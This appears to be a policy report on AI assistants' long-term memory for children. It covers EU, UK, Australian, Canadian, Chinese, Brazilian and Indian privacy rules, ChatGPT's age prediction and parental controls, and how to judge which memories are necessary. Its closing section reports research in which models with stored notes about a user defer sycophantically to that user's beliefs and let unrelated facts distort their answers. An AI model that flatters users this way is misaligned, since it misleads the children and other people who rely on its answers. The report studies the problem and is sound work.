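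Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. European authorities use nine indicators of high risk and generally expect an assessment when two are present. A memory feature open to minors usually has at least four: vulnerable users, sensitive data, evaluation of personal traits and large scale. In the assessment, the company must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains despite those measures, the company must consult the regulator before processing begins.

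If a company assessed a visible list of saved memories in 2024 and later replaced it with a background process that draws on many conversations, the risk has changed and Article 35 requires a review. An assessor should check the dates of the company's assessments and ask for both versions.

### The Digital Services Act and pending EU changes

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries, including social networks and marketplaces. Article 28 requires online platforms that minors can use to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. It also bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on applying these rules recommend the most protective settings by default and advise platforms not to switch on built-in AI chatbots automatically for minors or entice minors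 to use them. They also advise against recommender systems that continuously collect data on all or most of what a minor does on the platform. Although that advice concerns feeds, the same objection applies to a memory process that reads every chat.

The guidelines are not binding, and they do not cover most assistants because they apply only to online platforms. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. Snapchat, Instagram and X do this, so the guidelines cover the assistants inside them. A private conversation in the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini app is not dissemination to the public. If the Commission designated an assistant as a very large search engine, its provider would have to assess risks to minors, but Article 28 would still not apply. Micro and small enterprises are also exempt, which excludes some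 companion apps.

The GDPR had not changed by June 2026. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text of 21 May deleted three of the four main GDPR reforms. One of the deleted reforms would have made the definition of personal data depend on whether the company holding the data could identify the person. This would have made little difference to assistants' memory, because a provider that stores notes under a user's account can identify the user.

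The Commission's proposals on AI matter more. They would confirm legitimate interests as a possible basis for developing and operating AI systems, and add an exception for sensitive data that remains in those systems despite efforts to keep it out. Even as proposed, the exception would not obviously cover a saved memory about a panic attack, since a company that finds such data would normally have to remove it. In March 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, described the provisions on AI development as unresolved. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* mentions a further compromise text of 10 June but no decisive progress. An assessor should check where the negotiations stand before relying on any of these proposals.

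The Commission also included a Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, in its 2026 work programme. Its consultation on the act covered manipulative and addictive design and unfair personalisation. The act creates no new duties for providers until the EU adopts it.

### The UK Children's Code

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR as the UK GDPR and set the age of digital consent at 13. The 14-year-old can therefore consent alone, including to the use of health data, if they understand what they are agreeing to. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the law through a statutory code of 15 standards for services that under-18s are likely to use. The code is titled *Age appropriate design* but is usually called the Children's Code. Breaching it doesn't automatically break the law, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account, and a company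 that ignores it will find it hard to prove that it complies with the law.

The code makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in design. Companies may still pursue commercial aims, but they cannot defend a memory feature by showing only that children return more often when it is on.

The standard on default settings comes closest to settling whether long-term memory can be on by default. Settings must be "high privacy" unless the company can demonstrate a compelling reason for a different setting, taking account of the child's best interests. The ICO's *Default settings* explains that privacy settings apply when a company uses children's data to improve, enhance or personalise their experience beyond its core service. Long-term memory in a homework assistant fits that description almost exactly. Not having to tell the assistant their school year again is convenient for a child,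 but it is hard to call that a compelling reason.

The minimisation standard, which EdLaw reproduces, allows a company to collect and retain only the minimum data needed for the parts of a service in which the child is "actively and knowingly engaged". A child who asks for help with graphs is not knowingly engaged in a background process that updates a profile overnight. The standard also calls for separate choices over the different elements of a service, which a single switch for saved memories, history recall and inferred profiles doesn't provide.

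Profiling must also be off by default unless there is a compelling reason. The ICO's *Profiling* uses the GDPR definition, so the standard covers inferred profiles. When a child turns profiling on, the company needs measures to protect them from harmful effects, and the ICO singles out content that damages health or wellbeing. A company that runs an assistant therefore has to check how the assistant uses a note such as "lonely, seeks reassurance". If the note leads it to offer more and more late-night company instead of encouraging the child to see friends, the company has failed the standard even though the child chose the setting.

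The code allows parental controls, but the company must give the child suitable information about them and, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, show when monitoring is active. If a parent could read the assistant's saved memories, the 14-year-old would need to know that before typing anything about the separation.

### What has changed in Britain since 2025

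The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left the Children's Code in place and strengthened the law behind it. Under Article 25 of the UK GDPR, companies whose services children are likely to use must now consider how best to protect and support children, and recognise that children have different needs at different ages, as a matter of law and not only of guidance.

The law firm Howes Percival notes in *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI* that the Act also relaxed some limits on automated decisions. These limits apply to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the change has little bearing on whether an assistant may remember a maths topic.

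The Act also created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes safeguarding anyone under 18. A company relying on one of these doesn't have to weigh its interest against the user's. A note about suicidal statements would still need an exception for health data. UK law has one for protecting children from harm, which can apply without consent where asking for consent would defeat the purpose or isn't reasonable. Together, the two provisions give a provider a plausible route to keeping a short safety record about a British child, which New York's ban on reusing personal matters does not offer.

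The ICO has said less about memory itself. In January 2026 it published a report on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited human direction. The ICO describes these systems as combining language capabilities with tools, memory and adaptive decision-making, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026). An agent that can book, buy and search needs more information about its user than a tutor does, and Howes Percival warns that agents make minimisation and purpose limitation harder to apply. But the report is explicitly not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes. In *AI'll get that* (2026), the ICO promised to work with developers through 2026 so that they know what the law requires. It has also updated its guidance on children's information, and a forthcoming statutory code on AI is likely to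 add more on design and defaults, according to an article on Mondaq. Until that code is published, the Children's Code remains the best test of a memory feature in Britain.

### Australia's draft code

Australia is about to adopt some of the most detailed rules anywhere. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner must register its children's privacy code by 10 December 2026, according to the office's *Children’s Online Privacy Code*. Consultation on a draft ended in June, and the final text may differ. The draft covers social media, messaging and "designated internet services" that children are likely to use. The last category includes services that let people receive material over the internet, which is broad enough to cover an AI assistant.

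Section 9 of the OAIC's draft *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026) would let a company collect, use or disclose by default only the information about a child that is "strictly necessary" to provide its service. The OAIC's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026) defines "strictly necessary" as essential to deliver what the child signed up for, which excludes service improvement. It gives personalised content as an example of an extra that a child should be able to turn on or off. Long-term memory would therefore almost certainly have to be off by default. The rule would also apply to existing accounts once the code takes effect, so a company could not leave memory on for children who had joined earlier.

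If a child turned personalisation off, the company would have to take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify information it had collected solely for personalisation. This would include saved memories and inferred profiles, but not the conversation log, which the company also needs for the chat history. This is a better rule than one that only stops the assistant from using this information.

Children could consent for themselves from 15. Information about the 14-year-old's panic attack is sensitive, so the company would need a parent's consent and, if the child had enabled the collection, the child's agreement too. The draft lets a child under 15 consent alone when seeking health or legal support in connection with a parent. That might cover a conversation about a violent father, but probably not a panic attack at school.

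Consent would last 12 months at most, so a company could not keep using a health note based on consent given two years earlier. It also could not ask for a single consent covering several different uses. A child of any age could demand that the company destroy specified information, normally within 30 days. The company could refuse if it reasonably believed that destroying the information would seriously threaten someone's life, health or safety, which would protect some safety records. A child asking for access could also ask where the information came from, how long it would be kept and for an explanation of any automated profiling.

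### Canada and China

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its *Children's privacy code* on 20 October 2026. The code is guidance on how the existing federal privacy law applies to children, so it creates no new offences. Under the code, organisations should use the highest available privacy setting by default and get express consent for non-essential uses, with a separate choice for each optional feature. They should not use children's information to build profiles of them, and must not retain it longer than its purpose requires. A background memory process that runs unless the child objects would fail to meet several of these points.

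China regulates emotional companionship more closely than memory. Five government bodies issued rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, but not study tools, work assistants or question-answering services that don't do this. A maths tutor is therefore outside the rules unless it starts to provide this kind of interaction, which long-term memory makes easier.

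In China, providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. For other human-like services, they need a guardian's consent for children under 14 and must switch users they identify as minors to a special mode that lets parents receive safety alerts and an overview of use. Providers must let all users copy and delete their chat history, and they need separate consent to train models on sensitive information from conversations. China's general privacy law classes all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, so the consent rule for training covers even the maths topic in a 13-year-old's conversations.

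The full text, translated into Japanese by the law firm City-Yuwa as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets no deadline for deleting conversations. It also requires providers to collect more information. They must ask users for their age and for a guardian or emergency contact, and must contact that person promptly if the user appears to be in mortal danger.

### Brazil and India

Brazil's Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents has been in force since 17 March 2026, and a decree with detailed provisions followed the next day. *ECA Digital* (2026), by the children's rights organisation Alana, lists AI chatbots among the services the statute covers. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Brazil's Digital ECA* (2025), the statute also applies to foreign services that minors in Brazil are likely to use, and most of its duties are the same for children under 12 and adolescents.

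The statute requires the most protective privacy settings by default. Its clearest rule on profiling bars companies from profiling minors to target commercial advertising at them, or analysing their emotions for that purpose. An assistant would break this rule if it used the memory "lonely, seeks reassurance" to choose an advertisement, but not if it used it to choose a tone of voice. The duty on default settings and Brazil's general data protection law would still apply to that second use.

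India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 sets the strictest age line, treating everyone under 18 as a child. It requires verifiable parental consent for any processing of children's data and bans tracking, behavioural monitoring and targeted advertising. A process that reads all of a child's chats to infer moods looks very much like behavioural monitoring, and a parent's consent doesn't lift the ban. Schools and some other bodies have limited exemptions. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025, and the main duties are due to begin in May 2027.

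India requires companies to erase personal data once it has served its purpose, but its rules also require them to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year for certain government purposes. A provider that promises Indian children deletion within 30 days may therefore be unable to keep that promise. It could still immediately stop the assistant from using the information and store the required copy separately.

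| System and status | Age line | Default | Profiling rule | Retention rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, in force | Consent alone from 13 to 16, depending on the country | Only data necessary for each purpose | No general ban; explicit consent normally needed for health data | No longer than the purpose needs |
| EU: DSA guidelines, July 2025, not binding | Under 18 | Most protective settings; built-in chatbots not on automatically | The DSA itself bans advertising based on profiling minors | No fixed period |
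| UK: UK GDPR and Children's Code, in force | Code covers under-18s; consent alone from 13 | High privacy unless there is a compelling reason | Off unless there is a compelling reason | Minimum data, no longer than needed |
| Australia: draft code, final version due by 10 December 2026 | Under 18; consent alone from 15 | Only what is strictly necessary | Personalisation off by default | Destruction on request, with exceptions; consent lasts 12 months at most |
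| Canada: guidance, October 2026 | Consent depends on the child's capacity | Highest privacy setting | Organisations should not build profiles on children | No longer than the purpose needs |
| China: human-like AI rules, in force since 15 July 2026 | Guardian's consent under 14; special mode under 18 | Minor mode once the provider identifies a minor | No general ban; separate consent for training on sensitive data | No fixed period; users can delete chat history |
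| Brazil: child protection statute, in force since 17 March 2026 | Under 18 | Most protective privacy settings | Ban on profiling for targeted advertising | General data protection law applies |
| India: Act of 2023 and rules of 2025, main duties due in May 2027 | Parental consent under 18 | No processing before a parent consents | Ban on tracking and behavioural monitoring, with exemptions | Erasure when the purpose ends, but some data kept for at least a year |

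## How current assistants identify minors and set their memory

Most of these protections help the 14-year-old only if the provider treats the account as a minor's. ChatGPT now classifies personal accounts as under 18 or as 18 and over. Under-18 accounts have stricter content filters and no advertising, but in the United States, long-term memory is on by default for both groups.

### How ChatGPT decides that a user is a minor

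New ChatGPT users state their age when they create an account, and OpenAI's terms set the minimum at 13. In tests between July and September 2026 for the Youth AI Safety Institute's risk assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered accounts with ages from 13 to 19, and ChatGPT never asked them for proof. Relying on stated age therefore misses teenagers who lie about it. OpenAI also requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the sign-up process doesn't check for it.

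Linked family accounts give OpenAI a second source of information. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either the parent or the teenager can invite the other by phone number or email, and the other must accept. A teenager can link to only one parent at a time, and either side can end the link at any time. The steps OpenAI describes do not include checking that the adult is the child's parent, so a link alone does not amount to verifiable parental consent under COPPA.

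In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a third method, age prediction, in which a model estimates from how someone uses an account whether that person is under 18. At the time, OpenAI listed the account's age, usual times of activity, usage patterns and the user's stated age as signals. OpenAI's current help article, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), the notes of an April meeting with European online safety organisations, adds language and device settings. Because the three descriptions differ, an assessor should ask OpenAI for the full list.

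OpenAI's age prediction has had more effect since 18 August, when the company launched a mode for teenagers. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that ChatGPT automatically applies this mode to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The mode is a set of settings, instructions and filters within ordinary ChatGPT. The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at registration, and it can change over time.

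The European Union got age prediction later than other regions. OpenAI said in April that the feature was not yet available there, and in August Notebookcheck found that the help article still described the EU rollout as upcoming. The current article no longer mentions a delay. It also explains how users in Italy can exempt themselves from age prediction, which suggests that the feature has reached at least one EU country.

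The fourth method is an identity check by an outside company, Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI offers this check mainly to adults who want to leave the teen mode, and a child who registered as an adult has an incentive to avoid it.

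The help article on age prediction describes a single cutoff at 18 and no separate check for children under 13. An 11-year-old whom the system correctly places under 18 would presumably get ChatGPT for Teens, without the parental consent that COPPA requires once a company knows a child's age. OpenAI can't learn that the child is 11 from an estimate of "under 18", but it may well be able to from the conversations behind that estimate.

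### What age prediction costs other users

ChatGPT has to assess all its users, including adults, to find the minors. This counts as profiling under the GDPR. It may analyse adults' conversation topics for signs of their age even if they have switched memory off.

OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it with Persona, so people who don't want their conversations analyzed for age prediction can submit a selfie or a passport instead. Verification isn't available to every account. OpenAI also provides an email address for objections, but its help article doesn't cover what happens to an account after someone objects, and it gives no deletion date for the date of birth or age estimate that OpenAI receives.

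There is still a fair case for predicting users' ages. OpenAI already holds the conversations, and the result users see is a single age category. Without an estimate, a child who enters a false birth year gets none of the protections for minors. Legislators in New York and California are also pushing providers to determine users' ages.

The harder issue is how much of a conversation the system needs to read. Topics can reveal a great deal about a person, far more than the times of day when an account is active. If a user asks about simultaneous equations after school every weekday, that is already a strong hint that the user is a minor, and the system shouldn't also need to read messages about a panic attack or the parents' separation.

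*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to limit the analysis. The system first decides whether there is enough reason to estimate the speaker's age at all. A single school-related word, an emotional message or a mention of family isn't enough. Estimating age too readily means profiling people needlessly, but the system will miss children who need protection if it does so too rarely.

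Once it starts, the system has to attach each clue to the right person, since a parent asking about a daughter's homework uses much the same words as the daughter. It must also cite the words in the conversation that support its conclusion, which would give an auditor something to check.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Chinese dialogues they had generated from existing help requests, textbooks and curricula. It raised the F1 score for minors, which penalizes both missed minors and false alarms, by 6.37 percentage points over simply asking a model from the same family. That is a useful gain, but tests on generated dialogues can't show how often the method would fail with real children.

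When the evidence is insufficient, the system outputs "not a minor", although Zhang and colleagues warn that this doesn't verify adulthood. A memory feature should do the opposite and treat the user as a minor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a deployed service could ask the user or apply a cautious policy.

A provider can also rely less on age estimates by keeping memory off at first for all new accounts, an option that California's chatbot law leaves open. It would then not need to analyse anyone's conversations to choose the initial setting.

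### How often the estimates are wrong

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect", but its help article gives no error rate. The only figure for the system in use comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that it had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so if that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million children would be on adult settings.

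The true number is probably different, because teenagers who give their real age don't depend on the prediction. The Decoder also doesn't explain how OpenAI knew the users' true ages, or how many adults the system misclassified at that setting. A provider can nearly always catch more minors by misclassifying more adults, so either error rate means little without the other. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the rollout put some adults in the teen mode, but gives no number.

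The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the opposite error, in which a minor is treated as an adult. Its testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, both during and after school hours. They discussed puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework, and even stated that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never moved any of the accounts into the teen mode.

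The system considers an account's age and its use over time, and a week is a short history, so the result doesn't prove that ChatGPT would never have moved these accounts to the safer experience. But OpenAI told the European organisations that accounts default to that experience if there is any uncertainty about age. A user's age is surely uncertain when they claim to be 13 on an account registered to a 19-year-old. Memory was on in at least one of these accounts, so ChatGPT could in principle have saved "User is 13" while treating the user as an adult. From January, New York's law will make such a mismatch risky because it counts a user's own admission of being a minor.

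Predicting age from a child's voice also has problems, which matter for speakers and toys because young children tend to talk to AI rather than type. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of American children aged 5 to 11 to general-purpose models and asked whether the speaker was over 13. The models wrongly answered yes in between 2.5% and 42.5% of usable answers, depending on the model and the recording. The study didn't test any age check that a company uses, and because every speaker was a child, it didn't measure how often the models mistake adults for children.

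The same study shows why providers need to explain how they arrived at an error rate.

- **Text or sound:** From transcripts of 30-second recordings, Gemini and GPT-4o each classified more than half of the children as over 13. From the sound itself, the error rates were 11.6% and 2.5%. Stewart and colleagues note that many voice products still convert speech to text first, which removes the evidence in the child's voice.
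- **Repeated attempts:** With background noise added, Gemini was wrong in only 6.1% of answers. But the researchers queried it 27 times about each child, and it placed 67.9% of the children over 13 at least once. A child who can keep retrying an age check has a good chance of passing it.
- **Refusals:** On six-second clips, GPT-4o was wrong in 42.5% of the answers it gave, but it often gave none. If a service treated every non-answer as a child, the error rate would fall to 14.7%. If it treated every non-answer as an adult, the rate would rise to 80.1%.

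A test result can also stop being valid even if the company that built the age check changes nothing. In May 2026, OpenAI replaced one of the models in the study, and on the same scripted recordings its successor refused to answer any question about whether a speaker was over 13 or over 18. An assessor should ask for the version and date of any test, the number of attempts allowed, and what the service does when the model gives no answer. Stewart and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to treat a user as 13 or over only when the yes-or-no answer and a separate age estimate agreed. This brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

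### What happens to a misclassified user

When ChatGPT newly places an adult in teen mode, the adult keeps the account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Stricter filters and some feature limits apply until the adult verifies through Persona.

A minor on an adult account gets no such prompt. The child doesn't get the teen content protections and can see ads on a free account. The parents can't use parental controls or get their safety notifications, because these work only for accounts that OpenAI treats as a teenager's. The memory default, however, is nearly the same for adults and teens. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares the adult and teen versions on advertising, health data, safe search and several other points, but not on memory. Even if OpenAI predicted ages perfectly, the 14-year-old in the United States would still have memory switched on.

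The system can also classify a teenager as an adult too early. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes automatic transitions, which are still rolling out gradually. ChatGPT notifies the user about a week ahead, notifies any linked parent, and then removes the teen protections and ends the parental link. A parent cannot correct a mistake about the child's age, because only the teenager can complete the age check. If a check after the transition shows that the user is under 18, the family may have to relink the accounts.

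Other account settings stay the same, but the account holder now controls all of them. If a parent had switched memory off, the teenager could presumably switch it back on. The article also doesn't mention any review or deletion of memories at this point, even when the user really has turned 18, so an adult's account may still contain memories that ChatGPT saved when they were 14.

### Whether memory starts on for teenagers

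Parents have been able to turn off ChatGPT's memory for a linked teenager's account since September 2025. The illustration in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) shows "Reference saved memories" switched on, but this is weak evidence that memory was on by default, because the same illustration shows image generation switched off, and that setting is on by default today.

Better evidence came in 2026, when someone at the April meeting asked OpenAI whether model training was off by default for teenagers. According to the notes, training was on by default, as were the other settings. The current article on parental controls lists the memory default for a linked teenager as "On where available" and adds that memory may be off in some regions. OpenAI doesn't name the regions. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* attributes the difference to local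 regulations. If that is right, OpenAI already turns memory off for teenagers where it thinks the law requires it.

OpenAI's help articles on memory, parental controls and the teen mode don't specify whether memory is on by default for teenagers without a linked parent. The Youth AI Safety Institute created free and paid accounts for ages 13 to 17, some linked to a parent and some not, and found memory on by default in all of them. It tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area, so the finding covers the United States but may not apply in Germany or Britain. A regulator there could check by opening a new account for each age group and recording the settings before changing anything.

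If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot under California's law, OpenAI will have to change its default in the state by 1 July 2027. The regional settings suggest that this change would be technically easy.

### What the parent's switch controls

ChatGPT users may have separate switches for saved memories and history recall, called "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". According to OpenAI, turning off saved memories also turns off history recall, but users can turn off history recall and keep saved memories on.

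The parental controls list only "Reference saved memories". A parent can use it to stop ChatGPT from both saving notes and searching old chats, but can't use the controls to keep a visible note about dyslexia while blocking searches of months of old chats. A teenager whose account shows both switches could probably do this, but the parent would have to ask them to.

The article on parental controls doesn't explain how the parent's switch affects the newer memory summary. Accounts with this summary may show a single "Memory" control instead of the two older ones. An auditor should turn the switch off on a linked account that already has a summary and check whether ChatGPT still uses the summary.

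If the 14-year-old's account has the two older functions and a parent switches off saved memories, history recall also turns off, and OpenAI schedules the information it drew from past chats for deletion within 30 days. The original chats remain. OpenAI doesn't say that the switch deletes the saved notes, so the note about the panic attack may remain stored but unused until someone turns memory on again.

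OpenAI handles the parental setting for ChatGPT's Health feature differently. The feature, which is on by default for eligible teenagers, lets them connect health apps and medical records. When a parent turns it off, ChatGPT disconnects the sources and deletes the synced health data, and the teenager has to reconnect everything if the parent turns it back on. OpenAI could give parents a memory switch that works the same way, although the teenager would need a warning before losing useful notes.

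The user can delete memory in more ways than the parent can. The "Delete and turn off memory" control in the memory summary removes the information shown there and turns the feature off, but keeps the chats. Users can also delete individual saved memories, though OpenAI may keep logs of them for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

A teenager can also ask ChatGPT to forget something. In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, a tester posing as a 13-year-old described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from memory and recommended speaking to an adult. The Institute criticises this as helping a child hide symptoms. But a child should be able to remove a health note from the memory used to personalise answers, and ChatGPT can respond to the danger without keeping the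 note there. OpenAI's separate safety records are a better place for that information.

### How the assistants compare

The table describes the assistants as of early December 2026. "Not disclosed" means that the answer isn't in OpenAI's help articles on the feature. "Not checked" means that the company's current policy still needs to be looked up, so the company may or may not disclose the answer.

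| Assistant and account | Minimum age | Memory for minors | Default | Who can change it | Retention after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, teenager linked to a parent | 13 | Available, with regional limits | On where available; off in some unnamed regions | The parent, for the main switch | Chats: up to 30 days, with exceptions. Logs of deleted saved memories: up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, teenager without a linked parent | 13 | Available | Not disclosed; on in US tests | The teenager | Same |
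| ChatGPT, minor on an adult account | 13 | Available, because ChatGPT treats the user as an adult | On for users in general | The account holder | Same |
| Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Replika | Not checked | Not checked | On for users in general by mid-2026; not checked for minors | Not checked | Not checked |
| Alexa, Meta AI, Snapchat's My AI and AI toys | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

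The general defaults in the fourth row come from Jarin and colleagues' list. They don't show what a minor gets, because a company may exclude minors from the memory feature or the whole service. For each of these products, an assessor needs the terms of service, the help page on memory and the rules for teen or family accounts, all with their dates. A test account is also useful, since ChatGPT's articles left out the default for unlinked teenagers.

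Product settings may not cover everything a company keeps. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reports that Meta's privacy policy lets it use conversations with Meta AI to personalise content across its services. Meta might therefore still use an old conversation to personalise a child's feed, even if a setting stops the chatbot from mentioning it. Meta has also begun rolling out an "Incognito Chat" mode that, according to Axios, stores no data. An assessor would need to check whether minors can use it and whether they have to select it each time.

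### Which protections work without a parent

ChatGPT already protects minors by default in other areas. The sensitive content filter is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off themselves. OpenAI also currently shows them no ads. Both protections apply without a linked parent, so they help children whose parents don't know the settings exist.

ChatGPT's memory and model training are on by default. To turn memory off, a parent needs a ChatGPT account and must send the teenager an invitation, wait for the teenager to accept it, and then find the setting. The teenager can later undo the arrangement by unlinking the accounts, but ChatGPT notifies the parent.

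The number of families who complete these steps is unknown. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, ask OpenAI how many parents and teenagers have linked their accounts. They argue that similar controls on social media have done little for most families, who either find them confusing or never set them up. Engadget advises parents to consider turning memory off if they let a child use ChatGPT at all, but only parents who look for this advice will find it.

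## Judging which uses of memory are necessary

The laws described so far mostly limit a company to the personal data it needs, but none of them lists what a homework assistant needs to remember. An assessor has to decide that for each item, and can settle most cases by asking four questions.

1. What task does the item serve? "Choosing where to start the next explanation" is a task. "Personalisation" is not.
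2. Does the service work without it? If the child would lose only a few seconds of typing, the item is a convenience.
3. Would less detail or a shorter time do the same job?
4. Could the use harm the child, even when the assistant works as intended?

A company shouldn't save an item that serves no task. If an item is only convenient, the company can offer to save it in the reduced form identified under the third question, and the child can decline. If there is a serious risk under the fourth question, convenience isn't a good enough reason to save the item at all.

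The table applies the questions to the 14-year-old's eight items, taking homework help as the purpose.

| Item | Task it serves | Works without it? | Less detail or time | Possible harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Friendly greeting | Yes | The account name or a nickname | Makes the other notes easier to trace to the child | Don't save a separate note |
| School year | Setting the level | Mostly, since the topic often shows the level | Until the summer | Low | Offer to save, with an end date |
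| Maths topic | Starting where the last session stopped | Yes, but less well | Topic and recurring errors, for a few weeks | An old mistake could carry over | Offer to save, with an end date |
| Dyslexia | Clearer explanations | Less well | "Use short steps" | The diagnosis could surface in unrelated answers | Offer to save the instruction without the diagnosis |
| Panic attack at school | None in homework help | Yes | The current session | One event could become a standing description of the child | Don't save |
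| Parents' separation | None | Yes | The current session | Exposes the parents too, and could surface at a bad moment | Don't save |
| Football training times | Planning homework, if the child asks for a plan | Yes | "Busy on Tuesdays", for the season | Shows where the child will be and when | Save only the busy evening, on request |
| "Lonely, seeks reassurance" | None | Yes | No useful shorter version | May be wrong, and may encourage dependence | Don't infer it |

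Dyslexia is the hardest item to justify storing under European law, but the assistant needs only an instruction to use short steps, not the diagnosis. Many children without dyslexia would also like short steps, so a note asking for them reveals much less about this child's health. The panic attack has no similar substitute, and any safety record of it would serve a different purpose.

A companion app that defines its purpose as an ongoing friendship could justify keeping records of the panic attack and the loneliness under the first three questions. Only the fourth could then rule this out, so an assessor needs to know what evidence of harm there is and what a child would lose if the assistant did not keep them.

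### The case for remembering more

Much of a human tutor's value comes from remembering between lessons that a pupil drops the minus sign when moving a term across the equals sign, and that last week's explanation worked. A 14-year-old may be unable to describe that pattern, so an assistant without memory might not learn about it by asking.

Accessibility needs can also justify memory. A child who needs instructions in short steps shouldn't have to ask for them every evening, and some children will stop asking because it embarrasses them. Memory can also reduce the amount of sensitive text a provider holds. Without it, the child might type "I have dyslexia" into 30 chats, and each disclosure would go into the conversation log. A single note to "use short steps" would make most of those disclosures unnecessary.

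Some adults do value this kind of continuity. For *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 adults about controlling an assistant's memory. One let the assistant keep their professional background to avoid explaining it again, and another wanted an assistant to "get to know me a little bit".

Models can also use relevant memories well. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included 100 questions that a model could answer properly only by using stored notes about the user. The median model failed 16.5% of them, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, failed 2%.

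Neither study measured whether anyone learned more. A trial showing that pupils do better with an AI tutor wouldn't show that memory helps either, because the gain could come from the explanations and practice. To isolate the effect of memory, a company would have to compare the same tutor with memory on and off, and then test the pupils without the assistant. An assessor should ask for that comparison whenever a company defends memory on educational grounds. Until the company has the results, the benefit of remembering a pupil's errors is plausible enough to justify an optional note with an end date, but not a profile of the child.

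### How stored notes distort answers

Most of PersistBench concerns the harm that memory can do. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models notes about an invented user, ten on average, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the notes included facts from an unrelated part of the user's life, and an answer failed if those facts inappropriately influenced it. They call this failure cross-domain leakage. In another 200 cases, the question called for an objective answer and the notes recorded the user's beliefs or self-image. These answers failed if the model deferred to the user, which is known as sycophancy.

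The median model failed 53% of the leakage cases and 97.8% of the sycophancy cases. Leakage failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3, but even GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the sycophancy cases.

These rates don't show how often an assistant misuses memory in ordinary conversation. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made several models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any of three answers failed. The evidence that the notes caused the failures is more useful. Leakage failures fell by a factor of two to 12 when the researchers randomly swapped notes between cases, and removing the notes substantially reduced sycophancy.

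In Pulipaka and colleagues' benchmark, notes about education distorted answers about health in 61% of cases, by a conservative estimate. This was the worst combination of topics, and it matters for children who mostly use an assistant for school. A 14-year-old who asks about frequent headaches might be told about exam stress because the assistant has many notes about maths. The test used no children's data, and newer models have come out since, but the benchmark has been released, so an auditor can run it on the model a company uses.

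Other studies find that memory makes some assistants more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested five models on requests for personal advice. Adding a memory profile of the user was associated with a 45% increase in overly agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% from GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. A regulator therefore has reason to check each assistant for the problem and to reject a company's claim that it is unavoidable.

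*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests a situation closer to homework help. It uses generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception over several turns, then measures how far the assistant departs from the correct answer. Across three memory systems and five models, assistants with memory were more sycophantic than assistants that read the original conversation. Extracting notes from the conversation substantially increased the effect. One likely reason is that a note can preserve what the user believed but omit the correction that followed.

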